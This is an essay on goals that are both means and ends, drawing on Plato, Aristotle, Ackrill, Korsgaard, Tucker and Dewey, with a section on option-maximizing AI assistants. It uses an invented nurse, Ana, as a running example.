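# Goals that are both means and ends, and whether a measure of options can classify them

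## Means, ends and goals that are both

In the philosophy of value, a means is something a person values for what it brings about, and an end is something a person values for its own sake. For example, a bus ticket is a means for almost everyone who buys one, and listening to music is an end for most listeners. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about, and final value is the value it has for its own sake. Many of the things people care about most have both. People study, work and keep up friendships partly for the sake of doing so and partly for the results. A goal that someone pursues in both ways is a mixed goal.

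A related distinction is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it has through its relation to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because they then have what they need, which is good in turn perhaps because it pleases them. According to the entry, this chain of explanations must eventually end at something that is simply good and whose goodness explains the goodness of everything before it. This allows something in the middle of the chain to be good in itself as well, as a mixed goal is. The entry also notes that philosophers have customarily treated "in itself" and "for its own sake" as the same idea, though there may be more than one idea here.

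An invented example will help to clarify the terms. Ana is a nurse who finds her work meaningful and earns a wage from it. She takes an evening history course, which she enjoys and which could qualify her to teach. Her friend Bea is good company and covers her shifts when Ana can't work them.

### Where "consummatory" comes from

The word "consummatory" describes an activity that fulfils a want, as opposed to one that prepares for its fulfilment. It comes from "consummate", to complete, not from "consume", though eating is the stock example. Wallace Craig, who studied pigeons and doves, contrasted the word with "appetitive" in a 1918 paper, "Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts". Appetitive behaviour starts an instinctive cycle and consummatory action ends it. The biographical entry *Craig, Wallace* ranks the paper as his most important. The neuroscience article *Medial Preoptic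 Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area* credits Craig only with the pair of terms, and attributes the older division itself to Charles Sherrington.

Biologists still use the terms "appetitive" and "consummatory". In the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, the appetitive phase of eating covers foraging, hunting and moving towards food, all of which vary with circumstances and improve with learning. Consummatory acts then fulfil the goal and satisfy the need. Some researchers object that the boundary between the phases is hard to locate exactly, at least in sexual behaviour. *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area* mentions this objection but keeps the terms because changes to hormones and neurons affect the two groups of behaviour differently. That is decent evidence that the split reflects a real difference in how an animal works. This conclusion also fits the finding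 in *Wallace Craig's Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts* (2018) that researchers cite Craig's paper more now than in earlier decades, especially in articles on causal mechanisms.

Craig's terms, though, classify acts by their place in a sequence, while "means" and "end" classify things by why someone values them. The two classifications roughly agree for a hungry pigeon, which searches first and does so in order to eat, although the meal also fuels the next search. They don't agree for Ana's history course, because the same two hours in the classroom satisfy her curiosity about the past and prepare her for a job. The evening can't be divided into a preparing stage followed by a fulfilling one.

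### Assistants that maximize options

The contrast between preparing and fulfilling has a newer use in research on AI assistants. The usual way to build a helpful machine is to have it infer what a person wants from their behavior, then help with that. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) point out that this can go wrong because people may act badly by the standard of their own goals, may not know what those goals are, and may change their preferences. An option-maximizing assistant avoids guessing what a person wants by increasing the number of outcomes the person can bring about and letting them choose. Myers and colleagues compare this to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions instead of deciding the best outcome in advance.

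Some AI assistants rely on an option metric, a formula that scores a situation by how many outcomes a person can bring about from it. The usual one is empowerment, which measures in bits how much a person's actions can determine later states of the world. In *AvE* (2020), an early version of the idea, the assistant makes it possible for the person to reach the goal alone, sometimes by moving an obstacle out of the way. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. They trained a language model to write only the predictable next stretch of code and to stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

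This suggests a theory of human goals. If an assistant can help Ana without knowing what she wants, it must give her things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, free evenings or qualifications. These look like means, and what she later chooses to do with them looks like the end. On this theory, gathering options is instrumental and using them is consummatory, so one could classify a person's activities by checking whether each one adds to the person's options or uses them up.

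The engineering does not depend on this step, and there are early reasons to be wary of it. First, the coding assistant suits its task because few programmers write boilerplate (the repetitive parts of a program) for pleasure, so they lose nothing they care about when the assistant writes it. An assistant that did the predictable parts of Ana's history essays might well take away some of what she enrolled for. Second, options may themselves be ends. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes power and freedom as well as knowledge and friendship. Someone who values being free to leave a job they never intend to leave values that option as an end.

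Options also stand in for the person's goal, and *AvE* states that its method cannot do better than an assistant that already knows that goal. Options also belong to particular people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes cases in which an assistant increases one person's options and reduces a bystander's. Each shift that Bea covers gives Ana a free evening and takes one from Bea. Whether that is a loss to Bea depends on how she feels about doing a friend a favour, which a count of her free evenings doesn't measure.

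### Plato's and Aristotle's classes of goods

Philosophers have long recognized that a goal can be both a means and an end. In Book II of Plato's *Republic* (357b–358a), Glaucon, one of the speakers, divides goods into three classes. Benjamin Jowett's *Introduction and Analysis* summarizes them as goods desirable in themselves, goods desirable in themselves and for their results, and goods desirable for their results only. Glaucon's examples of the first class are joy and the harmless pleasures. Knowledge, sight and health belong to the second. The third includes physical training, medical treatment, practicing medicine and making money, which are burdensome but which people put up with for the rewards.

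Glaucon classes medicine as a burden, so he would class Ana's nursing as one too. She would disagree, and so would people who run for pleasure, since he also lists physical training as a burden. The classes depend on why a person wants something, and two people can want the same thing for different reasons. Glaucon is mainly interested in justice. Socrates puts it among the goods that a happy person will love both for themselves and for their results, and Glaucon replies that most people consider it a burden, worth bearing for the reputation it brings. To settle the matter, he asks Socrates to defend justice without appealing to its rewards or reputation.

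Aristotle opens his *Nicomachean Ethics* by dividing ends into activities and products that are separate from the activities that produce them, as a ship is separate from shipbuilding. He holds that where there is a separate product, it is better than the activity. In Book I, chapter 7, he names honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues as things that people choose both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Happiness is the one end that nobody chooses for the sake of anything further. The Greek word, *eudaimonia*, means something nearer to "the best possible life" than to a pleasant state of mind.

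Aristotle's test for separating activities from preparations seems to depend on how the activity is described. The test is whether the activity is complete at every moment. Someone who is seeing London Bridge has already seen it, whereas building a house is not complete until the house stands. Judson (2009), in *John Lloyd Ackrill*, recounts a problem that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Ackrill found with this test. Walking ought to count as a process on its way to completion, but anyone who is walking has already walked. Describing the activity as walking from A to B solves this, but then hearing, which Aristotle thought complete at every moment, can be described as hearing a symphony, which is not complete until the last bar. The same difficulty arises every week for Ana, who has studied history by ten past seven but will not have taken the course until the summer.

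Ackrill made his best-known argument in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1980), first given as a lecture in 1974. He proposed that "for the sake of" can relate a part to a whole, as well as a means to a separate result. If the phrase covered only means to separate results, happiness would have to be something separate that honour and virtue produce, perhaps a psychological condition, and it would be puzzling that Aristotle calls it a life of activity. Ackrill's examples are that a person putts for the sake of a round of golf, and plays golf for the sake of a good holiday. Putting is part of playing golf, unlike driving to the course, which comes before the golf and helps bring it about. Ackrill calls putting and golf "constituents" of their wholes, rather than "necessary preliminaries" to them. A constituent means is something a person does for the sake of a whole of which it is a part.

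The activities that make up the best life can be ends in themselves and also be for the sake of that life, because the life consists of them. Constituent means are also harder to replace than ordinary ones. A train can replace a bus if both reach the same town, but replacing golf with sailing makes for a different holiday, even though it may be equally good.

Aristotle may not have meant this. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* had earlier argued that he conflated two conceptions of the single end, one of them an "inclusive end" that includes a person's various desires. Judson reports that Ackrill himself thought the last book of the *Ethics* contradicts the first by devoting the best life as far as possible to one activity, contemplation. Scholars still disagree about the first book too. The golfer is an example of the relation Ackrill described, whichever reading of Aristotle is right.

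### Four ways of being both

Goods in Glaucon's mixed class have two kinds of value, but the class does not specify how the two are connected. Ackrill's golf example illustrates one kind of connection, and Ana's life contains at least three others. The provisional classification below was made for her case and does not come from Plato, Aristotle or Ackrill. Some goals will fit more than one description.

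In the simplest case, a goal that is both a means and an end has two separate benefits, and either could apparently disappear without affecting the other. Ana enjoys her history course, and the course may get her a teaching post. The classes would be just as interesting if schools stopped recognizing the qualification, and the qualification would still be worth having if the lecturer were dull.

A goal can also be part of a valued whole, as putting is part of golf. For example, Ana and Bea have supper together most weeks. They like the suppers for their own sake, and would also say they have them for the sake of the friendship. Having supper together is part of their friendship, and neither of them thinks of it as a way to produce that friendship.

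Nursing is harder to classify. Ana takes pride in dressing a wound well, and if a machine took over the dressings she would miss doing them, even if the patients healed just as quickly and her pay stayed the same. So the work is not only a means to her. But if she learned that the dressings had never done anyone any good, she would no longer do them for love, because she loved doing something that helped. Philosophers call this kind of end conditional, because its worth depends on its being useful.

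Bea covers shifts for Ana because the two are friends. If Ana kept up the friendship to secure cover, Bea would presumably notice before long, and both the cover and the friendship would end. The friendship is therefore useful to Ana only if she values it as an end. The dependence runs the other way in her nursing, which would lose its worth if it stopped being useful.

### The removal test

The removal test, the traditional way to find out whether something is an end, is to ask whether a person would still choose it if nothing further came of it. Aristotle uses it in I.7 to argue that people choose honour and the virtues for themselves, since they would choose them even if nothing resulted. Glaucon applies much the same test when he requests a defence of justice without its rewards. The philosopher G. E. Moore later used a related isolation test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of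 Philosophy, he asked which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Moore's test concerns the goodness of a thing in an otherwise empty world, whereas the removal test concerns a person's choice and leaves the rest of that person's life unchanged.

The test should work best when a course has two separate benefits, because one can be removed without affecting the other. If the teaching qualification were cancelled and Ana still attended, that would show that the course is an end for her. To find out whether it is only an end, one would also have to ask whether she would take it for the qualification if she didn't enjoy it.

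A "no" can be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enjoyment is worth 3 to Ana, the prospect of teaching is worth 4, and the fees and tiredness count 5 against the course. She enrols because 7 is more than 5, but she would drop out if either the enjoyment or the qualification were removed, because the remaining 4 or 3 is less than 5. Her two answers therefore suggest that the course is neither an end nor a means, when it is both. Removing the drawbacks along with the result fixes this. The question becomes whether she would go if the class were free and she had nothing else to do that evening. With that change, the test works well enough for the history course.

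The test also gives the right answer about the friendship. If Bea moved to a hospital across the country and could never cover another shift, Ana would still want her as a friend. But the test cannot show how the two kinds of value are linked. The reverse question is whether Ana would keep the cover if she stopped caring about Bea. She probably would not keep it for long, because the cover comes from the caring.

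Constituent means cause a different problem for the test, because the words "nothing further" don't settle whether to remove the whole along with the effects. A good holiday is not an effect of the golf, so perhaps it should stay when the effects are removed. In that case the golfer says yes, and nobody learns that the golf was for the sake of the holiday. If the whole should go too, a round of golf still makes sense, since people play golf on ordinary weekends. But putting without a game is rolling a ball into a hole, and a golfer who has no interest in that may still love to putt. Ana's suppers are like the putting. Without the friendship, a supper with Bea is a meal with a colleague, and whether Ana would choose that is little evidence about the suppers she actually has.

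The removal test misclassifies nursing. Ana would stop if the work did patients no good, so the test counts nursing as a mere means for her, like the bus ticket. But a person has no reason to mind when something else does the job of a mere means equally well, and Ana would mind the machine doing hers. Removing the cost, which corrected the result for the history course, does not help here, because she would not put useless dressings on people even for free on a quiet evening. The test rests on the assumption that people would go on valuing what they value for its own sake whatever its effects, and that is not true of Ana's nursing.

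## Korsgaard's distinction between final value and intrinsic value

The removal test goes wrong with Ana's nursing because it doesn't separate how Ana values the work from where the work gets its value. Taking the results away comes closer to checking the second. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard drew this distinction in an influential paper, *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). The paper concerns the goodness that makes a thing worth choosing, rather than the rightness of actions or the moral worth of people.

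### How people value a thing, and where its value comes from

Korsgaard's first distinction, between ends and means, concerns how people value a thing. She counts as a means anything people value for the sake of something else, such as tools, money and chores. Her second distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. She thinks philosophers are mistaken when they contrast "intrinsic" with "instrumental", as they often do, because the two terms belong to different distinctions. The opposite of "intrinsic" is "extrinsic", and that of "instrumental" is "final".

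Because the distinctions answer different questions, crossing them gives four cells.

| | Value in itself (intrinsic) | Value from another source (extrinsic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone values it as an end** | A good will, according to Kant | Happiness, according to Kant |
| **Someone values it as a means** | A person whom a schemer merely uses | A bus ticket |

For Kant, a good will is good whatever it achieves. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant holds that it is good only in someone who has a good will.

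The bottom left cell isn't empty, because the rows record people's attitudes, and attitudes can be mistaken. Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of a schemer who treats a person, who has value in herself, as a mere means to his plans. She also mentions a miser, who makes the opposite mistake by valuing money for its own sake. The miser's money goes in the top right cell, so a thing can be in the top row without being good as an end.

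Discussing the paper in *Distinguished Distinctions*, Pakaluk (2007) saw it as a sign of trouble that one distinction concerns what people value and the other concerns what is valuable. He proposed defining both in terms of goodness and giving each a counterpart for correct valuing. Langton later made a similar change. In the same discussion, Eric Brown gave an ancient example of the top right cell. He said the Stoics thought health valuable for its own sake, but only on a condition, and so did not count it as good in itself.

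### What goes wrong when the distinctions merge

If listening to music is good only because people enjoy it, its goodness depends on something besides the music and is therefore extrinsic. Anyone who takes "extrinsic" to mean "instrumental" has to conclude that listeners use music as a means to pleasure. The same reasoning applies to walks, jokes and good company, leaving pleasure as the only end. Korsgaard counts this among the serious consequences of confusing the two distinctions. On this view, Ana uses her history course to get enjoyment much as she uses the bus to get to class. But Ana enjoys learning history, which is part of taking the course rather than a later result of it.

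Korsgaard's more general argument is a dilemma about how far goodness depends on what people care about. Following Langton's account of it, the steps are roughly these:

1. Being intrinsically good is one thing, and being someone's end is another.
2. Suppose that the things that are good as ends are exactly the things that are intrinsically good. Then either people's valuing explains the intrinsic goodness, or the intrinsic goodness explains why people ought to value those things as ends.
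3. If the valuing comes first, whatever anyone has as an end is intrinsically good. This makes goodness too subjective. A bully who enjoys humiliating people for its own sake would be pursuing something intrinsically good.
4. If the intrinsic goodness comes first, things are good as ends whether or not anyone takes an interest in them. This makes goodness too independent of people, and it begins to look like luck that human beings can care about what is good.
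5. A theory can avoid both results if some things are good as ends although their goodness comes from elsewhere, including from people's interest in them.

G. E. Moore would have stopped at the fourth step, because he accepted its conclusion. Korsgaard disagrees with his view that no good end gets its goodness from outside itself, but she doesn't accuse him of missing the difference between the two distinctions.

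Langton keeps the distinctions, with amendments, but rejects their link to objectivity. She argues that extrinsic value can be objective and that intrinsic value can be merely subjective. If so, the dilemma needs more support than Korsgaard gives it, since classifying a thing's value as intrinsic or extrinsic doesn't settle how much that value depends on anybody's opinion. The argument about music is stronger because it relies only on the observation that a thing's value can depend on something else without the thing being a means to it.

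### Ends that are good on a condition

In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard (1986) prefers a theory from Kant, which she calls rationalist and places between subjectivism and objectivism. Subjectivists say that things are good because people want or enjoy them, and objectivists such as Moore say that people ought to want things because they are good. On the rationalist view, a thing is good if there is sufficient reason to bring it about. That reason starts from human needs and desires, as subjectivists say, but a desire isn't always a sufficient reason.

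Her argument then works backwards from ordinary choices. A means is good only if its end is good. Most ends are good only because human beings have certain needs and desires, so they need justifying too. A desire can't complete the justification, because it may itself be bad. The justification is complete only if it reaches something unconditionally good. Kant's candidate is rational choice. According to the argument, people regard their ends as good when they have chosen them rationally, so they must regard their own capacity to choose as the source of that goodness. Korsgaard wrote in 1983 that goodness "flows into the world from the good will".

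The last step is the most doubtful. Langton points out that happiness could depend on a good will in at least three ways. Happiness might help a person act well, a person with a good will might deserve it, or such a person's choice might make it good. Korsgaard relies on choice, while Langton thinks Kant mostly had desert in mind. Korsgaard has since revised the argument. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, report that she gave up the idea that whatever confers value must already have it, and came to think that people also confer value on themselves.

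These disputes don't undermine the notion of a conditional end, which is something that a person values for its own sake but that is good only if some condition holds. For Kant, happiness is a conditional end, whether the condition is desert or choice. The 1986 paper also gives everyday examples, such as reading detective stories in the evening to relax. Detective stories have a place in life because people can't work without rest, but the reader, unlike someone going to the dentist, reads them for pleasure. Korsgaard describes this as choosing something "as an end under the condition of its utility".

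Korsgaard's architect is closer to Ana. The architect loves building houses, takes pleasure in using her skill, and starts another house as soon as she finishes one. She doesn't build only to have the house, but the house gives the work its point, and her kind of life is possible only as long as someone needs houses. Korsgaard explains that building has conditional value because it is a process with a product, and that it is also an end for this architect because it is an activity worth doing. The same explanation fits Ana's nursing well, with healed wounds in place of houses. It also explains why the removal test failed, since taking away the benefit to patients takes away the condition on which nursing is good.

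Korsgaard uses conditional ends to solve a puzzle in Aristotle, who ranks contemplation above politics partly because nothing further comes of contemplating. It is strange to praise something for being useless, and Plato's Socrates calls the class of goods that are both means and ends the "fairest". Korsgaard suggests that Aristotle's three classes are really means, conditional ends and unconditional ends. On this reading, the usefulness of politics is a sign that it is worth doing only while there are wrongs to put right, not something that makes it worse, whereas contemplation would be worth doing even in a life with nothing wrong in it.

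She adds that when a conditional end is also a means, its usefulness is part of what makes it possible to choose it as an end. Her example is a walk, which she says people find pleasant because they need exercise. Her claim seems too strong if applied to all mixed goals. Ana's life illustrates four ways a goal can be both means and end, and the claim fits nursing best. It doesn't fit the history course, because Ana would find the Tudors just as interesting if no school ever hired her.

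### The coat, the pan, the pen and the dress

Korsgaard's best-known example from 1983 is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka were warmer. Someone might list the coat with travel and adventure among the things they want out of life, so it isn't only a means of keeping warm. But the coat is "essentially instrumental", because nobody would think about coats if the cold didn't affect human bodies. It is an end whose value depends on many physiological, economic and symbolic conditions. The same is true of her "gorgeously enameled frying pans". Their owners may love them for their looks, but presumably the pans wouldn't exist if nobody cooked.

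The coat is a slightly less convincing example than the pan. Refusing the parka shows that the buyer wants more than warmth, but the buyer may want the coat for another effect, such as impressing the neighbours. Testing this would require offering something equally warm and equally impressive. The pan is more convincing because someone can enjoy looking at it while alone in the kitchen.

Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen helped bring about a great deal of good, but it no longer serves that purpose. Kagan thinks it would be reasonable to value the pen for its own sake now, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. Without its history, the pen would probably not have this value. It is a better example than the coat in one respect, because people who value the pen now do not rely on it to free anyone else.

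Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that final value need not be intrinsic, and their example is a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. But they think her argument for this fails because the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make the thing good or whatever makes those features count. They draw a comparison with chess, where a move is legal because of the position on the board, but the position has that effect only because people have adopted the rules. Similarly, human desires might make a thing's features count, while people desire the thing only for features internal to it. Its value would then be intrinsic, in their sense, although it would have no value without the desires.

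An example of non-intrinsic final value must therefore be good because of its relation to something else. The dress meets this condition because people value it for having belonged to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the objection that the dress is merely a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that a wish for connection may explain why a person came to value the dress, even if the person doesn't use it as a means to anything. Their reply seems right as a point about motives, though some admirers surely do want the connection and would give up the dress for a long conversation with someone who knew her.

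### Valuing a thing neither as an end nor for its effects

Langton's wedding ring example shows that two rows are not enough. Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage. He doesn't value it purely for itself, because an identical ring from a shop would not do. He doesn't value it for its effects either, such as the unease he feels when he notices it while flirting. By Korsgaard's definition the ring is a means, because he values it for the sake of something else, but it would be odd to call it an instrument.

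Langton's second example shows a gap in the other distinction. Penicillin could have cured people for thousands of years before anyone knew about it, so it had instrumental value while nobody valued it at all. Instrumental value therefore has to appear among the ways of having value as well as among the ways of valuing. Her amended scheme has two parallel lists:

- **Having value:** a thing can have value in itself or from another source. Value that comes from a thing's effects is one kind of value from another source.
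- **Valuing:** a person can value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. Valuing it for its effects is one way of valuing it for the sake of something else.

Langton offers this as a friendly amendment, and Korsgaard could accept it without harm to her position, since it keeps the top right cell. One could also reply for her that "for the sake of" was always wider than "for the effects of". In the 1986 paper she writes of things that are means to a worthwhile life or constituents of it, the distinction Ackrill drew with his golfer. That reply covers putting but not the ring, because a marriage doesn't need a ring as one of its parts. Langton's third category seems worth having. Ana probably keeps a few things for Rudolph's reason, such as a mug from her first ward.

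### Whether final value must be intrinsic

Miles Tucker defends Moore against all four philosophers. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, he argues that the examples fail under definitions of final value that Moore's opponents themselves use. On one definition, a thing has final value only if it doesn't have that value because something else is valuable. Tucker's argument about the pen has three premises. First, if the pen has final value, it has it because it had instrumental value. Second, it had instrumental value because something else was valuable, in this case what the Proclamation achieved. Third, if A holds because of B, and B because of C, then A holds because of C. So the pen has its value because something else was valuable, and by the definition that value can't be final.

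The same argument applies to the coat, since Korsgaard says that its value depends on its use. Tucker's argument about the dress is slightly different. He says that people would not value it as they do if Diana had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life and actions. He finds the same problem with two other definitions of final value. On one, a thing has final value only if people have reason to care about it for its own sake, and on the other, only if it contributes directly to the value of the world.

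One reply is to weaken the definition, so that value counts as derivative only when a thing has it solely because something else is valuable. The pen's value would then count as final, because it depends partly on what happened to that particular pen. Tucker answers that a knife's instrumental value would also count as final, because it depends partly on the shape of the blade. The weaker definition therefore fails to distinguish final value from ordinary instrumental value.

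That answer rules out the weaker definition, but other parts of his argument are open to dispute. Some philosophers deny that "because" always carries over, though Tucker says in his dissertation, *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017), that he finds their counterexamples unpersuasive. More importantly, he interprets "for its own sake" so that if a person cares about one thing because another is worth caring about, she does not care about the first for its own sake. This is very close to what the two sides disagree about. Ana cares about dressing wounds well because her patients' health matters. Under Tucker's interpretation, she can't also care about it for its own sake, which is hard to reconcile with her reaction to the machine.

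Tucker thinks that the examples are cases of sentimental value, which a thing has because it can stir someone's feelings. He counts this as neither instrumental nor final value. He accuses his opponents of assuming that whatever is not a mere means must be an end, and of inferring that something is valuable from the fact that people value it. Final value, he says, is value from an impartial point of view, while sentimental value is always value for a particular person. His explanation fits the dress very well but the frying pan less well, since a stranger with no feelings about the pan could see that it was handsome. Tucker admits that his argument may not cover a few examples, such as a forest that people value because no one has touched it.

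Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* also gives a positive argument that intrinsic value is the basic notion. Tucker imagines a friendship between Linus and Sally that is good only if it makes them happy. One could say that the friendship has value on that condition, or that a larger fact has value unconditionally, namely that they are friends and their friendship makes them happy. Counting both would count the same good twice. Tucker prefers the larger fact because it contains everything that explains the value. Since one can enlarge any conditional good in this way, what is ultimately good is always good in itself.

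This is a reasonable way to add up the good in a life or a world, and Tucker takes that to be the main task of value theory. It is less useful for sorting goals. The larger fact about Ana is that she dresses wounds and they heal, but the same is true of a colleague who does it only for the wage. The two nurses differ in how they value the work, so telling them apart requires Korsgaard's first distinction, regardless of which facts have intrinsic value.

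Dale Dorsey argues against Moore that instrumental value can itself be intrinsic, because it is a disposition, a power to bring about something good under the right conditions. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together, even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, penicillin has the power to cure infections because of its chemistry, even in a sealed jar. If its instrumental value is this power, the value may depend only on what penicillin is like in itself. Moore's way of marking off ends would then fail, because some means would have intrinsic value too. The bottom left cell of the grid would also have members that nobody had misjudged.

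The natural objection is that penicillin's power to kill bacteria is good only if there are people whom infections harm. In a world without patients, penicillin would have the same chemistry but presumably no value. Dorsey's side can reply that penicillin has the power to cure patients *if there are any*, and that it keeps this power in a world without them. Which view is right depends on whether instrumental value is the power itself or the worth of having that power available. Langton, who classes all instrumental value as extrinsic, would presumably say the second. Dorsey claims only that instrumental value is sometimes intrinsic, and that is enough to show that "intrinsic" is a poor synonym for "final".

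### Goodness as goodness for someone

Korsgaard further challenges the category of intrinsic value in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a book manuscript she presented at New York University in 2025. She argues that everything good is good for someone, and that this explains why it is good. By "someone" she means, at least primarily, a human being or an animal. On her view, goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, not a property the thing could have alone. The pragmatist John Dewey also rejected value that is independent of all circumstances, though for different reasons.

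Moore thought that "good for Ana" could only mean either that something is good and Ana has it, or that it is good that Ana has it. Korsgaard objects to the first reading that if a carrot were good for a rabbit because carrots are good in themselves and the rabbit has one, a carrot would be just as good for a cat. Friendship, similarly, is good for people because of something in human nature, and it would do nothing for a solitary animal. She says the second reading reverses the explanation. It is good that someone has friends because friends are good for that person.

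This doesn't make everything that benefits someone worth promoting. A steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but nobody should help him improve it. Korsgaard therefore still calls something simply good when, on reflection, it is worth pursuing by some action that is right. She calls this final goodness. So she keeps ends in her later theory but rejects goodness that has nothing to do with anyone. If she is right, Tucker can't demand that final value be impartial in the sense of being good for nobody in particular, because nothing is good in that way.

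The main difficulty is comparing worlds with different inhabitants. Most people think a world full of happy people is better than one full of miserable people, but if the two populations don't overlap, the first world isn't better for anyone. Korsgaard answers that the comparison makes sense only as a question about which world to create, and that a creator would owe the best available life to "whoever gets created". The happy world is better for them, whoever they turn out to be. This will not satisfy those who think the creator has this duty because the happy world is better. Korsgaard explicitly says the reverse, that the happy world is better because the creator ought to choose it.

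### Ana's goals in the grid

Ana values her wage and her bus ticket as means, and their value comes from what they buy. The history course and nursing are mixed goals, so they belong in both rows, which Korsgaard's first distinction allows. The suppers with Bea belong in the top row and, as constituents of the friendship, arguably in Langton's third category as well.

The columns separate Ana's goals much less. Moore would look for goals that are good in themselves, and might find one in her affection for Bea. On Korsgaard's 1983 view, all of these goals get their value from a person's rational choice, so they all belong on the extrinsic side. On her 2025 view, they are good because they are good for Ana, her patients or Bea. On either view, the wage and the friendship are in the same column, although Ana cares about them in very different ways.

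The split between instrumental and consummatory activities therefore follows the rows, as far as it follows either distinction, because whether an activity fulfils a want depends on what the person wants, not on whether the activity would be good in an empty world. The match is rough, since the split is supposed to put each activity on one side, while most of what Ana does belongs in both rows. But it does mean that an activity can be more than preparation even if its value depends on its results. When Ana dresses a wound well, she is already doing something she wanted to do, even though she would see no point in it if wounds never healed.

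## Dewey's argument that means and ends form a continuum

Korsgaard lets one activity belong in both rows of her grid, but she treats valuing it as an end and valuing it as a means as separate attitudes. John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist philosopher who judged ideas by what happens when people act on them, thought that philosophers had exaggerated this separation. In his view, means and ends form a continuum. People work out what is worth aiming at while they work out how to get it, and whatever they reach becomes a step towards something else. If he is right, most goals are both means and ends, like Ana's history course.

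Dewey usually writes "intrinsic" for the value of things people enjoy for their own sake. That is closer to what Korsgaard calls final value.

### Prizing, appraising and the end-in-view

In *Educational Values*, chapter 18 of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey distinguishes prizing something, which means holding it dear, from appraising it (he writes "apprizing"), which means judging how much it is worth, usually against something else. Prizing takes no thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes it as more a tendency to act than a feeling, and says that an infant who turns towards a human voice is already prizing something.

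Appraising begins when people can't act on a liking, or when acting on it turns out badly. Suppose a woman who can't digest lactose enjoys ice cream and then notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She has to decide whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. If she settles on the lactose-free kind, she has a new liking that, unlike the old one, is based on reasons.

She now has an end-in-view, an aim that a person holds provisionally to guide present action and may revise. An end-in-view is an idea, so it differs from the outcome. Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, points out that a man's idea of the house he is going to build is not the finished house. The idea helps him decide what to do next, so Dewey counts the idea itself as a means.

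Dewey illustrates this in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) with shooting and sailing. He says people threw and shot things before they had targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. A sailor steers by the stars without sailing to them, and even the harbour is mainly the place where the sailor's activity will need a new direction, since arriving starts something else. In "Aims in Education", chapter 8 of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey explains that foreseeing an end makes people look for the available means and the obstacles, put the steps in a sensible order, and compare courses of action. For example, someone who knows that stagnant water breeds mosquitoes, and that mosquitoes can carry disease, can do something about the water.

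### The walker and the ditch

In an example from Dewey's book *How We Think*, a person walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She first thinks of jumping it or building a bridge, and each thought is a rough description of both the problem and its solution. She looks more closely and sees that the ditch is too wide to jump, but that she could drag a nearby log to the narrowest part and walk across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the example. The log is narrow at one end, the walker has poor balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She began by treating the lake as settled and the ditch as the problem, but now she wonders whether she wants to go to the lake at all.

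The ditch lowers the value of going to the lake but not the value of being there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values an afternoon at the lake at 10 and the walk at −2, so going has a value of 8. The risk of crossing on the log subtracts another 12, which brings the total to −4, and she stays where she is. The afternoon still has a value of 10, so she would cross at once if someone showed her a safe footbridge and the bear wandered off.

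Dewey could answer that going is the only thing she can choose. She can't have the afternoon without some route to it, so the 10 is not the worth of any option she has. That is true and matters for her decision, but the 10 and the 12 are still different kinds of quantity, because the 10 is what she wants from the afternoon and the 12 is what she would give up to have it.

Dewey's other answer is that appraising sometimes changes the liking itself. A man who normally buys cheap, hard-wearing suits needs one for job interviews. He can't just apply his usual priorities, because this suit has an unusual purpose and a better-paid post may change what he can afford and what he likes. He has to decide how much style matters this time, and in doing so he may come to prize it more than he did before. No fixed number here corresponds to the walker's 10, because the man sets the weights while he is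 choosing. This is better support for a continuum, but it covers only some choices, since the walker's fondness for lakes doesn't change over the afternoon.

### The argument in premises

Dewey never sets the argument out as a list, but its steps are roughly these:

1. To choose an aim sensibly, a person has to judge what pursuing it is worth.
2. That judgment has to include the cost of the means.
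3. Every end, once someone reaches it, has further effects, and the judgment has to include those as well.
4. To count an end's further effects is to treat the end as a means to them.
5. So nobody can fix an end in advance as merely an end.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and people who ignore them can do a lot of damage. Dewey thinks that someone who settles on a single end, whether health, honesty or the welfare of a country, stops noticing the other effects of their actions. He compares this to holding a finger so close to the eye that it hides a mountain. In his 1938 essay, he makes the same complaint about the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky, who said that only what really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible. Dewey accepts this principle but objects that Trotsky deduced the means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history instead of examining what class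 struggle actually produces.

The third premise is true in nearly every case. Even a quiet evening with a record leaves the listener rested, or late for bed.

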